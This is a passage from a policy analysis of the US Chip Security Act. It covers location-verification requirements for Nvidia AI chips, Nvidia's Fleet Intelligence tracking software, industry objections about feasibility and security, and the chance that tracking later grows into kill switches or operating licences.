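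Before the Act appeared, Nvidia had said that it could not track its products after selling them. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips, disagreed. He told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters supported him. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Alphabet was already tracking the AI chips in its own data centres to protect them from theft. But Alphabet controls those buildings, so it didn't need a check that a dishonest owner couldn't defeat.

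In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help combat smuggling. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, arguing that its requirements were new and untested and might not be feasible.

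These positions conflict less than they seem to. Fleet Intelligence showed that a willing customer could report where its chips were, but the Act needs a check that works even when customers want to lie. The association could reasonably doubt that anyone had tested such a check on a large scale. Its suggestion that the whole requirement might be infeasible is harder to defend, because later versions of the bill also accepted audits and declarations.

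In November 2026, Foster gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's private position, saying that the company's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that of course they could comply. They had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster co-sponsors the Act, so he has an interest in calling it workable. But his account is consistent with a quote published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, in which Nvidia calls software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

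That same month, Nvidia came under much greater pressure. Huang resigned for 11 days after reports of his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under US criminal investigation over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. Lawmakers then demanded to know what Nvidia had known about the diversion of its chips.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use the Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it will verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to appoint a chief compliance officer.

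Nvidia made this decision under pressure, though no law yet required it. Huang faced closed-door interviews with congressional committees the next day and a public hearing on 3 December, while negotiators were settling the text of the defence bill. The copier makers had also volunteered a control while officials were considering an import ban. Nvidia may also have hoped to show that its own software was sufficient, which would give it more influence over the eventual rules.

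The requirement applies first to the companies that are easiest to reach. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about a tenth of what Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2025. Moran names Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius as neoclouds that the change could affect. Their shares rose about 9 percent after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect tracking to drive customers away. But smugglers often buy through shell companies that look nothing like an established cloud provider, and a requirement limited to neoclouds might not apply to them.

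How well the software resists cheating also depends on how it determines a chip's location. A customer can easily disguise a network address by sending traffic through another country. Signed and timed replies would be much harder to fake, as long as the chip's key stayed secret.

### Objections about security and trust

Industry groups argue that a location check needs to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the government requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that this requirement is circular, because nobody can validate a check worldwide without first deploying it. It points out that working prototypes exist on H100 chips, which already send out data about their temperature and power use. The reply makes a persuasive case that the check is possible, but prototypes give little evidence of how often it would wrongly flag honest customers.

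Even a low rate of false alarms could be a burden. Suppose the government required weekly checks on a million chips, and network faults prevented one in a thousand from confirming its location. Exporters would have a thousand failures to investigate every week, and any they couldn't explain would go to the Commerce Department, where CBO expects only ten additional employees. Starting with high-risk buyers, as the June text permits, would reduce the number of false alarms and provide the evidence that industry groups want.

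The check could also introduce a flaw that outsiders could exploit. The June text requires the Commerce Department to study whether stronger controls would create new vulnerabilities and to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity. It also has a clause against controls that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) used only "undermine", so the later wording tolerates minor weaknesses. Some tolerance may be unavoidable, because almost any new software carries some risk.

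The Commerce Department could also keep a record of every covered chip, its location and its current user. Rehman wants Congress to require the record because it would help with enforcement and perhaps with verifying a future treaty. But a complete record would attract foreign spies, as the carriers' wiretap systems did.

Suspicion of such controls can affect a supplier. In 2025, China's regulator alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip contained hidden controls, which gave Chinese companies a reason to avoid Nvidia. The allegation's effect on purchases is hard to separate from that of trade restrictions. Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, and it has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to ship there. But the allegation did not end Nvidia's sales in the region, where it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the three months to October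 2026, according to Eastland.

American rules already keep Nvidia's best products out of China, so a location check would mainly apply to buyers in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf, from which smugglers might send chips onward. These buyers would lose little if the American government knew which country their data centres were in, but they would have more reason to worry if it could switch the data centres off.

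### From finding chips to licensing them

From the start, Foster's plan included a power to disable chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that he wanted regulators to make rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The May 2025 bill required only location checks at first, but it set no limit on kill switches. It also directed the Commerce Department to study workload verification, which would check what a chip was computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

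The limit appeared in the July 2025 draft. Under this clause, nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a control that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The June 2026 amendment keeps the clause and no longer mentions workload verification or altering smuggled chips. Negotiators had not yet released their text when Scott gave his approval, so the final law may not include the clause, but Eastland's report of minimal changes makes a major reversal unlikely.

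The clause protects buyers less than its wording suggests, because it prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require kill switches but doesn't forbid them. Another clause preserves the department's existing powers under export law, and officials might try to use those to require a kill switch. A maker would then have to argue that the powers didn't extend that far.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This could fix a weakness of the location check, which smugglers can evade by keeping a chip offline. If the chip needed a valid licence to run, they would have to break the licence check itself.

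If Congress passed such a bill, it would be a clear case of drift, though it would happen in public and opponents could contest it. Chips that already signed messages for a location check would have part of what a licence check needs, and makers might be able to add the rest through firmware. Foster's party takes control of the House in January 2027, so his proposal may get further than it could have in 2025. Buyers who had accepted location checks on the understanding that nobody could use them to turn off their chips would have good reason to oppose the bill.
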